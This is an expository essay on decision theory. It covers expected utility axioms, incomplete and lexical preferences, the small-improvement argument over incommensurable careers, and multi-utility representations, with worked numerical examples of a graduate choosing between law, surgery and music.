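# Decision theory for agents with incommensurable goals, and whether people have a utility function

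## What a utility function is and which assumptions produce one

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose between options, and how they ought to choose, often without knowing what the outcomes will be. An agent is anyone who can deliberate and act, usually a single person. In the standard version, expected utility theory, each possible outcome has a number called its utility. A rational agent prefers the option with the highest average utility, where each outcome's utility is weighted by its probability.

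A graduate has two offers, one to train as a surgeon and one to play in an orchestra. The careers differ in pay, security, usefulness to other people and daily routine. Can a single number represent how much she wants each career, all things considered?

Utility represents an agent's preferences, so it can differ from both salary and happiness. *Decision Theory FAQ* (crazy88, 2013), a primer co-written for an online forum, gives the usual reason for not using money as the measure. Many people would take a million dollars for certain over an even chance of three million or nothing, although the gamble is worth 1.5 million on average. To someone who owns nothing, the first million matters far more than the next two. If $0, $1 million and $3 million have utilities of 0, 1,000 and 1,500 for this person, the sure million has an expected utility of 1,000 and the gamble 750. Utility also differs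 from happiness because someone may prefer the harder and less cheerful of two lives.

### Preferences and lotteries

To prefer A to B is to find A the more desirable or choiceworthy of the two. To be indifferent is to find them exactly equal. A lottery is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability, and its expected utility is the sum of the utilities of those outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

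EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + …

Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, applies the formula to a person choosing between walking and taking the bus to an appointment. Walking gets them there a little late, with a utility of −1. The bus arrives early in light traffic (utility 1) and very late in heavy traffic (−2). If heavy and light traffic are equally likely, the bus has an expected utility of −0.5 and is the better choice. If heavy traffic has probability p, the expected utility of the bus is 1 − 3p, so walking is better when p exceeds two thirds.

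Averaging utilities requires more than a ranking of outcomes. At the start of the twentieth century, the economist Vilfredo Pareto and other "ordinalists" held that choices reveal only a ranking. On their view, a person's choice of tea over coffee shows that they rank tea higher, but not by how much. This would make averages of utility meaningless, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows with an example. Suppose one gamble gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first averages 3 and the second 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order, but the second gamble now averages 5, higher than the first.

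The philosopher Frank Ramsey saw in 1926 that asking people about gambles as well as sure things could reveal more than the ordinalists' ranking of outcomes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern rediscovered the idea, and in their 1944 book on game theory they worked out which preferences allow it to succeed.

### The four axioms

Their conditions, in the form now usual, are four.

*Completeness* is the assumption that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. The graduate therefore prefers surgery, prefers the orchestra, or is exactly indifferent between the two.

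*Transitivity* requires that an agent who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk must prefer tea to milk.

*Continuity* requires that if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, then she is indifferent between B and some lottery over A and C. So no outcome is so terrible that she would refuse every gamble containing it, however small its chance. Many people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small risk of death, even though they feel that no such risk is worth taking for ten dollars.

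The last axiom is *independence*. If the agent likes A at least as much as B, she also likes a gamble between A and a third option at least as much as a gamble between B and that same option at the same odds. A traveller who prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam also prefers "Bangkok on heads, home on tails" to "Amsterdam on heads, home on tails", because the two gambles differ only in where she goes if the coin lands heads.

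Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds a fifth condition, which other presentations treat as a technicality. The agent must be indifferent between a lottery whose prizes are other lotteries and a one-stage lottery that gives the same overall chance of each final prize.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences meet these conditions if and only if some utility function represents them, meaning that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. A result of this kind is called a representation theorem. If an agent's preferences meet the conditions, an observer can describe her as though she calculated expected utilities, even if she never does.

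### Building the numbers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the construction with three holidays. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can assign a utility of 1 to Cardiff, the best outcome, and 0 to Amsterdam, the worst. Both numbers are arbitrary, like the choice of 0 and 100 for the freezing and boiling points of water.

The traveller now chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that gives Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise. She takes the lottery when p is close to 1 and Bangkok when p is close to 0, and at some value in between she is indifferent. If that value is 3/4, the lottery has an expected utility of 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. Bangkok is just as good to her, so its utility is also 3/4. If she were indifferent at p = 1/20 instead, Bangkok's utility would be 1/20, which would make it barely better to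 her than Amsterdam.

Outcomes outside the original range fit on the same scale. If she is indifferent between Cardiff for certain and an even chance of Dublin or Amsterdam, then half of Dublin's utility equals Cardiff's utility of 1, so Dublin has a utility of 2.

We can now use these utilities to work out which of two tickets she should choose, even though nobody has asked her to compare them. The first gives Bangkok with probability 0.8 and Amsterdam with probability 0.2. The second gives Cardiff with probability 0.55 and Amsterdam with probability 0.45. The first has an expected utility of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 and the second 0.55, so she should take the first.

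The same answer follows without any mention of utility, which is roughly how the theorem works. The traveller regards Bangkok as equal to a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, so by independence she may swap one for the other inside the first ticket. That ticket then gives a 60% chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam, which she prefers to a 55% chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. By transitivity, she also prefers the original ticket to the 55% chance. The argument relies on completeness to ensure that she has an answer at every value of p, and on continuity to ensure that there is a break-even point.

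The method assumes that the agent maximises expected utility in order to find her utilities, which may seem circular. Schwarz replies that the method uses the principle in reverse, to infer desires from choices, as we do whenever we measure something we cannot observe directly. The method can still fail if an agent prefers B to A but prefers some intermediate outcome to every lottery between the two, because there is then no break-even point and the procedure yields no number.

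If we had set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, instead of 0 and 1, Bangkok would have come out at 4 instead of 0.75. Each new figure is four times the old one plus one, and in general any function a·u + b, with a greater than zero, describes the traveller's preferences as well as u does. On the second scale Bangkok has four times the utility of Amsterdam, but only because of the scale we chose, just as 20 degrees Celsius is twice 10 while the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Ratios of differences are the same on every such scale, because subtraction removes b and division removes a. For example, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok divided by the step from Amsterdam to Cardiff is (0.75 − 0)/(1 − 0) on the first scale and (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) on the second, and both equal three quarters.

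For the same reason, the numbers cannot be compared between people. Two travellers may share every preference described so far even though one loves Cardiff and the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives.

A ratio of this kind is a rate of exchange. The traveller would be just willing to give up Bangkok for a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. If the graduate has a utility function over whole careers, she has such rates for everything that matters to her in them, including patients saved and evenings spent playing Brahms.

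### Why a single function needs completeness

Suppose that the graduate, after long thought, prefers neither career. We can test whether she is indifferent between them by having the orchestra raise its offer slightly, say by five hundred dollars a year. Philosophers call this a sweetening, and write the original offer as A and the improved one as A+. If she had been indifferent between surgery and A, the extra money would make her prefer the orchestra. If she prefers A+ to A but still does not prefer A+ to surgery, then she was not indifferent. She has a preferential gap, which means she neither prefers one option to the other nor is indifferent between them.

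In *Comparative Incompleteness*, Karni and Vierø (2020) give a formal test for indifference based only on strict preference. An agent is indifferent between two options only when every option she prefers to one she also prefers to the other. The graduate prefers the sweetened offer to the orchestra but not to surgery, so the orchestra and surgery fail the test. In the paper's example, a patient must choose between a treatment that promises 20 years at 70% quality of life and one that promises 15 years at 90%. Multiplying years by quality gives 14 for the first and 13.5 for the second. But this calculation assumes a rate of exchange between length and quality of life, and a patient who finds the choice difficult may have no such rate.

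No single utility function can describe a person with a gap in their preferences, because of any two real numbers, either one is greater or they are equal. If either surgery or the orchestra gets the higher number, the function describes a preference that the graduate does not have. If both get the same number, then the sweetened orchestra, which must score above the plain one, also scores above surgery, and she does not have that preference either.

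Von Neumann and Morgenstern granted that allowing for people who can neither rank two alternatives nor call them equal "may even in a way be more realistic", and they thought that how often this happens was a factual question worth studying. They still kept the completeness axiom. The indifference curves that economists then preferred also assumed completeness, so their own theory was no worse in this respect. They also saw that a theory of a sort was possible without completeness, using a list of numbers instead of a single number, but they thought it more complicated and less satisfactory.

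In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), the mathematician Robert Aumann judged completeness, like some of the other axioms, inaccurate as a description of real life. Unlike those axioms, completeness also struck him as "hard to accept even from a normative viewpoint", a judgement that Karni and Vierø quote and share. He imagined someone who prefers cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, who prefers the lottery when those odds are swapped, and who, unlike the traveller who said "three quarters", declines to fix the break-even point any more closely. Aumann questioned whether rationality requires an exact answer, and he built a utility theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's that does without the axiom. Later work, including *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2001), represents incomplete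 preferences by a set of utility functions.

Economists often defend completeness by defining preference as a disposition to choose. Preferences are then automatically complete, because a person offered two options will end up choosing one. But someone who finds the options equally good and someone who cannot compare them may make the same choice, and we cannot distinguish the two cases from that choice alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists instead take preference to be a judgement that explains choice. On this view, completeness requires a judgement about every pair of options, and many deny that rationality demands this. The more common requirement, which goes back to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, is only that the missing preferences could be filled in without violating the other axioms.

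The lotteries of von Neumann and Morgenstern come with known probabilities, and careers do not. The best-known theorem that does without known probabilities is Leonard Savage's, from 1954. His options are acts, each of which leads to a particular outcome in each possible state of the world. From preferences between acts, he derived both a utility function and a unique set of probabilities for the agent. Preferences can reveal probabilities, on this approach, because a person who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails must think heads more likely. Bradley credits Savage with the first rigorous derivation of the two together, which Ramsey had anticipated. But Savage's first axiom is that preferences are complete and transitive, so his theorem doesn't apply to a graduate whose preferences have a gap either.

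Three questions remain. What should an agent do when her goals conflict and she has no rate for trading one against another, and can others exploit her because she lacks one? Do actual people have a single utility function, even approximately? If they do not, what does it mean to say that decision theory is about an ideal agent, and why should we care what such an agent would prefer?

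## Three ways in which goals can conflict

The graduate wants money, music and useful work, and neither surgery nor the orchestra gives her as much of each as she would like. Her goals conflict, but she may still have a utility function. If she would trade each goal for the others at some rate, she can satisfy all four axioms. If she puts one goal absolutely above the rest, she can still rank every pair of careers, but she violates continuity. If she has no settled way of weighing the goals, she may be unable to rank some pairs.

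### Goals with a rate of exchange

Raskoff's *Nudges and Incomplete Preferences* describes Alex, who cares about both health and taste and must choose between oatmeal and pancakes. In the usual model of rational choice, Alex trades health against taste at a fixed rate. Suppose oatmeal scores 8 for health and 3 for taste, while pancakes score 2 and 8. Oatmeal wins 11 to 10 if a point of taste is worth one point of health, but pancakes win 18 to 14 if it is worth two. Either way, Alex's utility function is a sum with one term for each goal.

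The rate can vary with how much of each thing a person already has. Suppose someone's utility is her salary, in thousands of dollars, plus ten times the square root of her free evenings per week. She would give up $10,000 a year for her first free evening, but only about $2,400 for her fifth.

Some philosophers call two values incommensurable when no general rate of exchange holds between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) explains that there may still be a ranking in each particular conflict. Completeness requires only that a person prefer one option in each pair or be indifferent between them, so someone who decides each case without a general formula can still have a utility function.

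A choice can also involve a loss that nothing can make up for. In the novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a concentration camp forces a mother to choose which of her two children will live. The same value, a child's life, is at stake in both options, but neither child could replace the other. The philosopher James Griffin warned against treating this kind of irreplaceability as evidence that two options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

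### One goal absolutely above another

A goal has lexical priority over another if no amount of the lower goal makes up for any loss of the higher. The name comes from dictionary order, in which every word beginning with A comes before every word beginning with B, and later letters matter only when the earlier ones are the same.

Suppose the graduate ranks careers by the years of life she would add to her patients, x, and looks at her hours of music, y, only to break ties. She prefers a career with 10.1 years and no music to one with 10 years and 5,000 hours of music. Her preferences are transitive, and they are complete because she prefers one of any two careers unless they match on both x and y, in which case she is indifferent. But in 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that no real-valued utility function can represent such an ordering when both quantities vary continuously.

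The proof supposes that such an assignment, u, exists and derives a contradiction. For each value of x, the graduate prefers one hour of music to none, so u(x, 1) is greater than u(x, 0). Between any two different real numbers there is a fraction, so we can pick a fraction r(x) that lies between these two:

u(x, 0) < r(x) < u(x, 1)

Now take any larger value, x′. The graduate prefers (x′, 0) to (x, 1), because it adds more years of life. Therefore

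r(x) < u(x, 1) < u(x′, 0) < r(x′)

So different values of x always get different fractions. But we can arrange all the fractions in a numbered list, and Georg Cantor proved that no such list can include all the real numbers. There are too few fractions to give each value of x its own, so u cannot exist.

If the higher goal comes only in whole units, a utility function does exist for outcomes that are certain. The function x + y/(1 + y) works because the second term never reaches 1 and so can never make up for a lost unit of x. But it fails for gambles. Suppose the graduate can have either an hour of music for certain, (0, 1), or a lottery that gives one extra year of life, (1, 0), with probability p and otherwise nothing. With lexical priority, she prefers the lottery whenever p is above zero and the music when p is zero. She is never indifferent, so her preferences violate continuity. At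 p = 0.1, the function wrongly ranks the music above the lottery, with expected values of 0.5 and 0.1.

The standard solution is to give each outcome a list of numbers instead of a single number. The agent calculates the expected value of each entry separately, compares the first entries, and uses the second only to break ties. At p = 0.1 the lottery becomes (0.1, 0) and the music (0, 1), so she prefers the lottery, as she should. The mathematician Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that preferences which satisfy the other axioms but not continuity can be represented this way. A lexical agent therefore has no single utility function, but her preferences are still complete and nearly all of the theory still applies to her.

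The trouble with lexical priority is how it treats small risks. Suppose someone's higher goal is never to cause a death and her lower goal is music. If she drives to a concert, there are 10 chances in 100 million that she kills someone. If she stays at home and cooks, there are 9 chances in 100 million that she starts a fatal fire. Counting a death as −1 and the concert as 100 units of music, the two evenings are:

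- concert: (−0.00000010, 100)
- home: (−0.00000009, 0)

She stays at home, and she would still stay at home if the concert were worth 100 million units. Music affects her choice only when two acts carry exactly the same risk. Almost everything we do changes the risk of a death slightly, so this almost never happens. In practice she acts like someone who cares only about the higher goal. By contrast, someone who counted a death as a billion times worse than losing a unit of music would go to the concert, because the extra risk would be as bad as losing 10 units and the concert would bring 100.

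If she ignored every risk below one in a million, her decision would depend on whether she considered her acts one at a time or as a single plan. She would ignore a risk of 0.9 in a million from one act, but not the combined risk of about one in 1,100 from a thousand such acts.

A weaker view keeps much of the appeal of lexical priority. Many people think that no number of concerts could justify killing someone, yet they drive to concerts, which carries a tiny risk of killing someone. The utility function x + y/(1 + y) describes such a person if x counts lives and y counts concerts. The total value of the concerts never reaches the value of one life, so no number of them outweighs a certain death, but one concert easily outweighs a tiny risk of death. These preferences satisfy continuity, so a person who refuses to give up one good for any amount of another may still have an ordinary utility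 function.

Such a refusal may not reflect a ranking. The philosopher Joseph Raz considered someone who is indignant at being offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. He denied that companionship simply ranks above money, since anyone who gave it up for money would then be acting against reason. He argued that refusing to treat the two as exchangeable is part of being capable of companionship. The psychologists Jane Beattie and Sema Barlas found that people chose most easily between money and things that lose value when traded, such as friendship. Beattie and Barlas took this as a sign that people follow a rule instead of calculating a trade-off. A person can follow such a rule in an experiment without applying it to a one-in-ten-million risk.

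### The small-improvement argument

Raz also provided the best-known example of options that resist ranking. A person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. The argument sweetens one of the options, as the orchestra did with its extra five hundred dollars, and runs as follows:

1. The legal career is not better than the musical one, and the musical career is not better than the legal one.
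2. The legal career with a slightly higher salary is better than the original legal career.
3. The legal career with the higher salary is not better than the musical career.
4. If the original careers were equally good, anything better than the legal career would also be better than the musical one.
5. So the original careers are not equally good (from 2, 3 and 4).
6. So neither career is better, and they are not equally good (from 1 and 5).

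The test that revealed the graduate's preferential gap is the same argument, applied to preference instead of betterness. Leonard Savage hinted at this older version in 1954, and in 1958 R. Duncan Luce published a form of it that he credited to Howard Raiffa.

The fourth step depends on transitivity. Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, points out that a defender of completeness can therefore reject transitivity instead. If one career must be better or the two must be equally good, then the first premise makes them equally good, and the second and third premises show that transitivity fails. Raleigh thinks the example shows only that we cannot accept completeness, transitivity and all three premises, and that we need independent reasons to decide which to give up. He leans slightly towards keeping transitivity.

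Giving up transitivity wouldn't make a utility function possible, though, because no assignment of single numbers to the options fits all three judgements. Anyone who wants a utility function has to reject or reinterpret one of them.

### What explains the hard cases?

Raz accepted the whole argument and held that the two careers are incomparable, meaning that reason does not determine a ranking between them. If he is right, completeness does not hold for value, and the preferences of a person who follows her judgements of value will be incomplete.

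Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, accepts the six steps but argues that options of this kind can still be compared. She thinks that "better", "worse" and "equally good" leave out a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, and a slight improvement to one would not make him the more creative of the two. Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in a single respect, that runs from Michelangelo down to a very bad sculptor she calls Talentlessi. Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. Chang argues that a slight change in one respect cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. Applying this to each step from Talentlessi back up to Michelangelo, she concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable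 too.

This resembles the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains does. Elson (2014) argues in *Heaps and Chains* that Chang's reasoning goes wrong in the same way, because "comparable" is vague. Chang had replied in advance that, unlike baldness, comparability does not seem to come in degrees, though she was not sure that this settled the matter.

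Chang also allows exceptions to her principle. Suppose we call one state of society better than another only if someone is better off in it and nobody is worse off. If two people's levels of well-being are 10 and 9 in one state, and 9 and 10 in another, this rule doesn't rank the states. If the first person's level in the second state then rises from 9 to 10, that state becomes better, so a small change has made the pair comparable. Chang concludes that her argument applies only where we can balance the relevant considerations against each other. This is a serious limit, because whether a person can balance their goals is often what is in dispute.

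Whether Raz or Chang is right matters less for the completeness axiom than for ethics. Someone who regards two careers as on a par neither prefers one to the other nor finds them exactly equal, so her preferences are incomplete on Chang's account too.

**Ignorance.** Donald Regan, a legal philosopher, held that one career is always better than the other or the two are exactly equal, even if we cannot tell which. On his view, a rational person facing Raz's choice should conclude only that she is uncertain. She isn't entitled to assert both the first and third premises, so the argument gives her no reason to doubt completeness.

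Chang replies with a case in which ignorance seems unlikely. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and finds that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better to her than the first cup of tea, but still not better than the coffee. Jeff McMahan suggested to Chang that the taster might still be missing something, because her memory of the coffee may fade before she drinks the tea. Chang therefore offers a choice between two dresses that are both in view. Her reply is stronger for preferences than for choices between careers, because a person may know what she wants without knowing which life would be better.

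Chang also gives a version of the argument that does not rely on anyone's judgement about a particular pair. The legal career is better than the musical one if the lawyer's salary is high enough, and worse if the salary is low enough. Chang finds it plausible that a single dollar could never take the legal career from worse to better, so at some salary it must be neither. The careers cannot be equally good at that salary, because then fifty cents more would make the legal career better and fifty cents less would make it worse, and these two salaries are only a dollar apart. But someone who believes in a hidden ranking can deny the assumption about the dollar. If there is an exact rate of exchange, the careers are equally good at some precise salary, and a one-dollar raise around that point does take the legal career from worse to better, however odd this sounds.

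**Conflicting reasons.** In 2010 Johan Gustafsson and Nicolas Espinoza argued that although we may have a reason to believe each premise, these reasons conflict, so we have no good reason to believe all the premises together. If one witness puts a suspect in Paris at noon and another puts him in Rome, each gives us some reason to believe a statement, but together they give us no reason to believe he was in both cities. Erik Carlson replied in *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued* (2011) that modifying one of the premises removes the conflict. Even if Gustafsson and Espinoza are right, their objection only blocks an argument against completeness and gives no reason to think completeness is true.

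**Vagueness.** John Broome reinterprets the premises instead of rejecting them outright. He thinks it is indeterminate whether the legal career is better, just as it may be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Philosophers call the many acceptable ways of making "better" precise sharpenings. On each sharpening, either one career is better or they are equally good, but the answer varies between sharpenings. The legal career is better on some of them, so the first premise is not definitely true. Espinoza had argued in *The small improvement argument* (2008) that the argument cannot distinguish this indeterminacy from true incomparability.

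On this account, completeness holds only in a weak sense. The claim "one career is better, or they are equally good" is definitely true because it is true on every sharpening. But no single ranking is definitely correct, so the agent still lacks a single utility function to maximise.

Chang objects that we resolve vague cases and hard choices differently. Suppose Jack must classify Herbert, who is borderline bald, as either "bald" or "not bald". He may as well flip a coin, and if Jill classifies Herbert the other way, they have no real disagreement. But if Jack says Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo and Jill denies it, they do disagree, and each can offer arguments. Chang grants that there might be a special kind of vagueness whose borderline cases remain open to argument, but says its defenders would have to explain it.

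Broome no longer bases his case for vagueness on the "collapsing principle", which says that if X is definitely not better than Y, but it is not definite that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. In his chapter in Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022), he accepts a counterexample from Luke Elson, who prefers large countries for his holidays and does not otherwise care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but it is not definite that France is no better than Ireland. The principle therefore implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, which requires France to be definitely large. The same reasoning about France and China implies that France is definitely not large.

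Broome now relies on an example adapted from Jean-Paul Sartre, whose student in wartime France had to choose between caring for his mother and joining the Free French forces in Britain. Suppose that on Monday the student can stay or leave by a fairly safe route, and he stays. By Tuesday the safe route has closed, and he leaves by a dangerous one, which is definitely worse than the route he turned down. If staying is incomparable with both journeys, each choice was permissible and nothing explains what went wrong. If "better" is vague, the explanation is that he made at least one wrong choice on every sharpening of "better". Either the safe journey was better than staying, and he was wrong on Monday, or staying was at least as good as the safe journey and therefore better than the dangerous one, and he was wrong on Tuesday. We may be unable to say which.

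How much this supports vagueness depends on whether the student went wrong. He might have changed his mind, and Broome himself once held that such a person does nothing wrong.

### Choosing before the conflict is resolved

People often have to act before they have decided how to weigh their goals. In *Hard Choices* (1986), the philosopher Isaac Levi treated this as normal for rational agents. As Chang describes the view, unresolved conflict leaves open whether one option is better, the other is, or they are equal. Levi therefore allowed an agent to choose any option that is best according to at least one evaluation she still considers permissible, and he called such options "v-admissible".

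Suppose the graduate rates three careers from 0 to 10 for income and for music. Law gets 10 and 0, the orchestra 0 and 10, and teaching music 4 and 4. The economist Amartya Sen proposed that an agent may choose any option that no alternative beats. Sen's rule allows her to teach, since neither law nor the orchestra beats teaching on both ratings. Levi's rule does not allow teaching, because it is best for neither income nor music.

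Levi also counted compromises between the evaluations as permissible, but teaching is not best under any of them. If income has a weight of w and music 1 − w, law scores 10w and the orchestra 10(1 − w). One of these is always at least 5, while teaching always scores 4. If teaching scored 6 for each goal instead, it would be best for any w between 0.4 and 0.6, and she could choose it. The argument for Levi's rule is that, with the original scores, teaching is not the best choice however she resolves the conflict. Someone who doubts that she has to resolve it may prefer Sen's rule.

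Both rules often leave several options open. Andersson and Herlitz show that if we use a second standard to choose between them, removing an option we would not have chosen can change our choice. Suppose that a pear tastes better than an orange, and that an apple is incomparable in taste with both. The orange is the lightest and the pear the heaviest. We reject any fruit that tastes worse than another on offer, then take the lightest that remains. Offered all three, we reject the orange because the pear tastes better, and then take the apple because it is lighter than the pear. Offered only the apple and the orange, we take the orange because it is lighter.

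Levi's account challenges the view that rationality requires completeness, because it lets an agent act reasonably without a single ranking. *Small amendment arguments* reaches a similar conclusion from a formal study of the small-improvement argument and two variants of it.

### Can preferences be complete if values are not?

Chrisoula Andreou argues in *Incommensurable alternatives and rational choice* (2005) that incommensurable alternatives are compatible with complete preferences. Raz's version of the small-improvement argument is about which career is better, whereas the completeness axiom is about which career an agent prefers. The agent may prefer one career even if the values at stake don't determine which is better. Andreou also argues that reflection on incommensurability suggests that our preferences should be complete, even over incommensurable alternatives.

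Sartre's student illustrates why it might help to settle. If on Monday he had formed a lasting preference for staying over the safe journey, he would also have preferred staying to the dangerous journey on Tuesday, and would have stayed. He could have formed that preference without discovering that caring for his mother was better.

Wlodek Rabinowicz's analysis of value is compatible with Andreou's view. It holds that one option is better than another if rationality requires us to prefer it, and that two options are on a par if we may rationally prefer either one. If careers in law and music are on a par, two graduates with complete preferences could disagree, one preferring law and the other music, without either making a mistake. Parity between the careers would therefore not imply a gap in anyone's preferences.

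Chang's later work suggests that when a person's reasons do not decide between options, she can commit herself to one and so give herself a new reason to choose it. Raskoff regards settling a preference in such cases as an exercise of autonomy, but leaves open how anyone could do it rationally. In a dissertation, Anderson (2016) argues that agents can always either prefer one option or be indifferent.

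But a person may have this capacity and not use it. If the graduate still has no preference after the orchestra raises its offer, her preferences are incomplete now, even if she could complete them and would be wise to do so. Andreou defends completeness as a standard for the graduate to meet, but an observer would still lack the rate of exchange between surgery and music needed to work out the graduate's current utility function.

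## Describing conflicting goals with a set of utility functions

An agent whose preferences have gaps has no utility function, but most of expected utility theory still applies to her. If her preferences satisfy the other axioms, a set of utility functions can describe them exactly. She prefers one option to another only if no function in the set ranks it lower. Her preferences have a gap between two options when some of the functions rank the first higher and others rank it lower.

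### Aumann's one-way result

An agent weakly prefers one lottery to another if she prefers it or is indifferent between the two. In his 1962 paper without the completeness axiom, Aumann represented such an agent by a single utility function with two properties:

- if she prefers lottery p to lottery q, then p has the higher expected utility
- if she is indifferent between p and q, then their expected utilities are equal

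The reverse need not hold, because the function assigns a number to every career, including those the graduate cannot rank. Law may get a higher number than music even though she does not prefer it. *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (Evren, 2012) explains why such a function is still useful. If she takes the option with the highest expected utility, she will not prefer any other available option to it. But the function does not show which options she cannot rank, and it usually selects one option when she could reasonably choose any of several.

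In 1964 Aumann published a correction to one of his theorems. The theorem is false as he first stated it, but it holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, or if the continuity assumption is stronger.

### The multi-utility theorem

Dubra and colleagues, whose paper appeared in its final form in 2004, found a description that works in both directions. It uses a set of utility functions, U. An agent's preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and continuity if and only if there is a set U such that, for any lotteries p and q,

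she weakly prefers p to q exactly when EU(p) ≥ EU(q) for every function in U.

The theorem also assumes that she weakly prefers every lottery to itself, and that the set of prizes is compact, a technical condition that any finite set meets. If every function in U gives p at least as much expected utility as q, and at least one gives p more, she prefers p. If every function gives them the same expected utility, she is indifferent. If one function gives p more and another gives q more, she has a gap. When U has only one member, the theorem reduces to von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

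The continuity axiom has to change, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's version requires a break-even lottery to exist, and someone with gaps in her preferences may not have one. The new version applies when one sequence of lotteries approaches p and another approaches q. If she weakly prefers each lottery in the first sequence to its counterpart in the second, she must also weakly prefer p to q.

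A geometrical argument shows why a set of utility functions is enough to describe the agent's preferences. Switching from one lottery to another shifts probability between prizes, for example by moving ten percentage points from coffee to tea. Independence implies that whether the agent accepts a shift does not depend on her starting lottery or the size of the shift. Transitivity implies that if she accepts each of two shifts, she also accepts both together.

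We can picture each shift as an arrow from the same point. The arrows she accepts form a cone, because stretching or adding them gives other arrows she accepts, and continuity ensures that the cone includes its boundary. Any cone of this kind is the overlap of a set of half-spaces, each lying on one side of a flat surface through the cone's tip. Each half-space contains the shifts that do not lower the expected value of one particular utility function. If her preferences are complete, she accepts every arrow or its opposite, so the cone is a single half-space and one utility function is enough.

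Researchers in other fields now use the theorem too. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026), for instance, uses the finite-dimensional version to represent an agent's preferences in a quantum setting.

### Law or music, with an unsettled weight on pay

Suppose the graduate gives law a score of 8 for pay and 3 for fulfilment, and gives music 3 and 8. Pay has a weight of w and fulfilment a weight of 1 − w, but she cannot settle w more precisely than somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7. Each value of w gives one utility function:

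- law: 8w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 5w
- music: 3w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 5w

| Career (pay, fulfilment) | w = 0.3 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music (3, 8) | 6.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Law (8, 3) | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Law with slightly better pay (8.5, 3) | 4.65 | 5.75 | 6.85 |
| Law with much better pay (15, 3) | 6.6 | 9 | 11.4 |

Music scores higher than law at w = 0.3 and lower at w = 0.7, so she prefers neither. Raising law's pay score to 8.5 improves law at every weight, so she prefers the better-paid law job to the original one. But music still scores higher than the better-paid law job at w = 0.3, so she still prefers neither law nor music.

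To close the gap, law has to score higher than music even at the weight that favours law least. When w is 0.3, a point of fulfilment is worth 0.7/0.3, or 2⅓, points of pay. Music has five more points of fulfilment, so law needs a lead of more than 11⅔ points in pay, which means a pay score above 14⅔. At 15, she prefers law. A smaller increase in law's fulfilment score would also close the gap. If it rose from 3 to 6, with pay still at 8, law would score 6.6 at w = 0.3 and 7.4 at w = 0.7, which is higher than music at both weights.

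She therefore has a range of exchange rates instead of a single rate. A point of fulfilment is worth between 3/7 and 2⅓ points of pay to her. The narrower the range, the smaller the improvement needed to close the gap. If she could narrow w to between 0.45 and 0.55, a pay score of 9.2 would be enough.

Many sets of functions describe the same preferences. The functions for w = 0.3 and w = 0.7 are enough, because each career's score changes linearly with w, so a career that scores at least as high as another at both values also does so at every value in between.

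### Unsettled tastes and unsettled beliefs

In this example the graduate knows what each career offers but is unsure how much pay matters to her. People can also have gaps in their preferences because they are unsure what will happen. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) gives the example of someone who cannot decide between two insurance policies. They may not know how likely they are to fall ill, or how much risk they are willing to bear.

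The economist Truman Bewley provided the standard model of gaps in preferences that come from beliefs. The agent has one utility function and a set of probability distributions she considers plausible. She weakly prefers one act to another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in the set.

Suppose the graduate settles on w = 0.5, but music's pay score of 3 was only an average. The score is 5 if the orchestra keeps its public grant and 1 if it loses it. If the probability of keeping the grant is π, the expected utility of music is

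0.5(1 + 4π) + 0.5 × 8 = 4.5 + 2π.

If she can say only that π is between 0.25 and 0.75, music's expected utility is between 5 and 6. Law's is 5.5, which is within that range, so there is a gap. The gap remains if law's pay score rises to 8.5, because law's expected utility is then 5.75, still within the range.

News about the grant would close this gap. Music would score 6.5 if the grant were safe and 4.5 if it were gone. The same news would not help a graduate whose weight on pay could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, because either way law would still be better at some of her weights and music at others.

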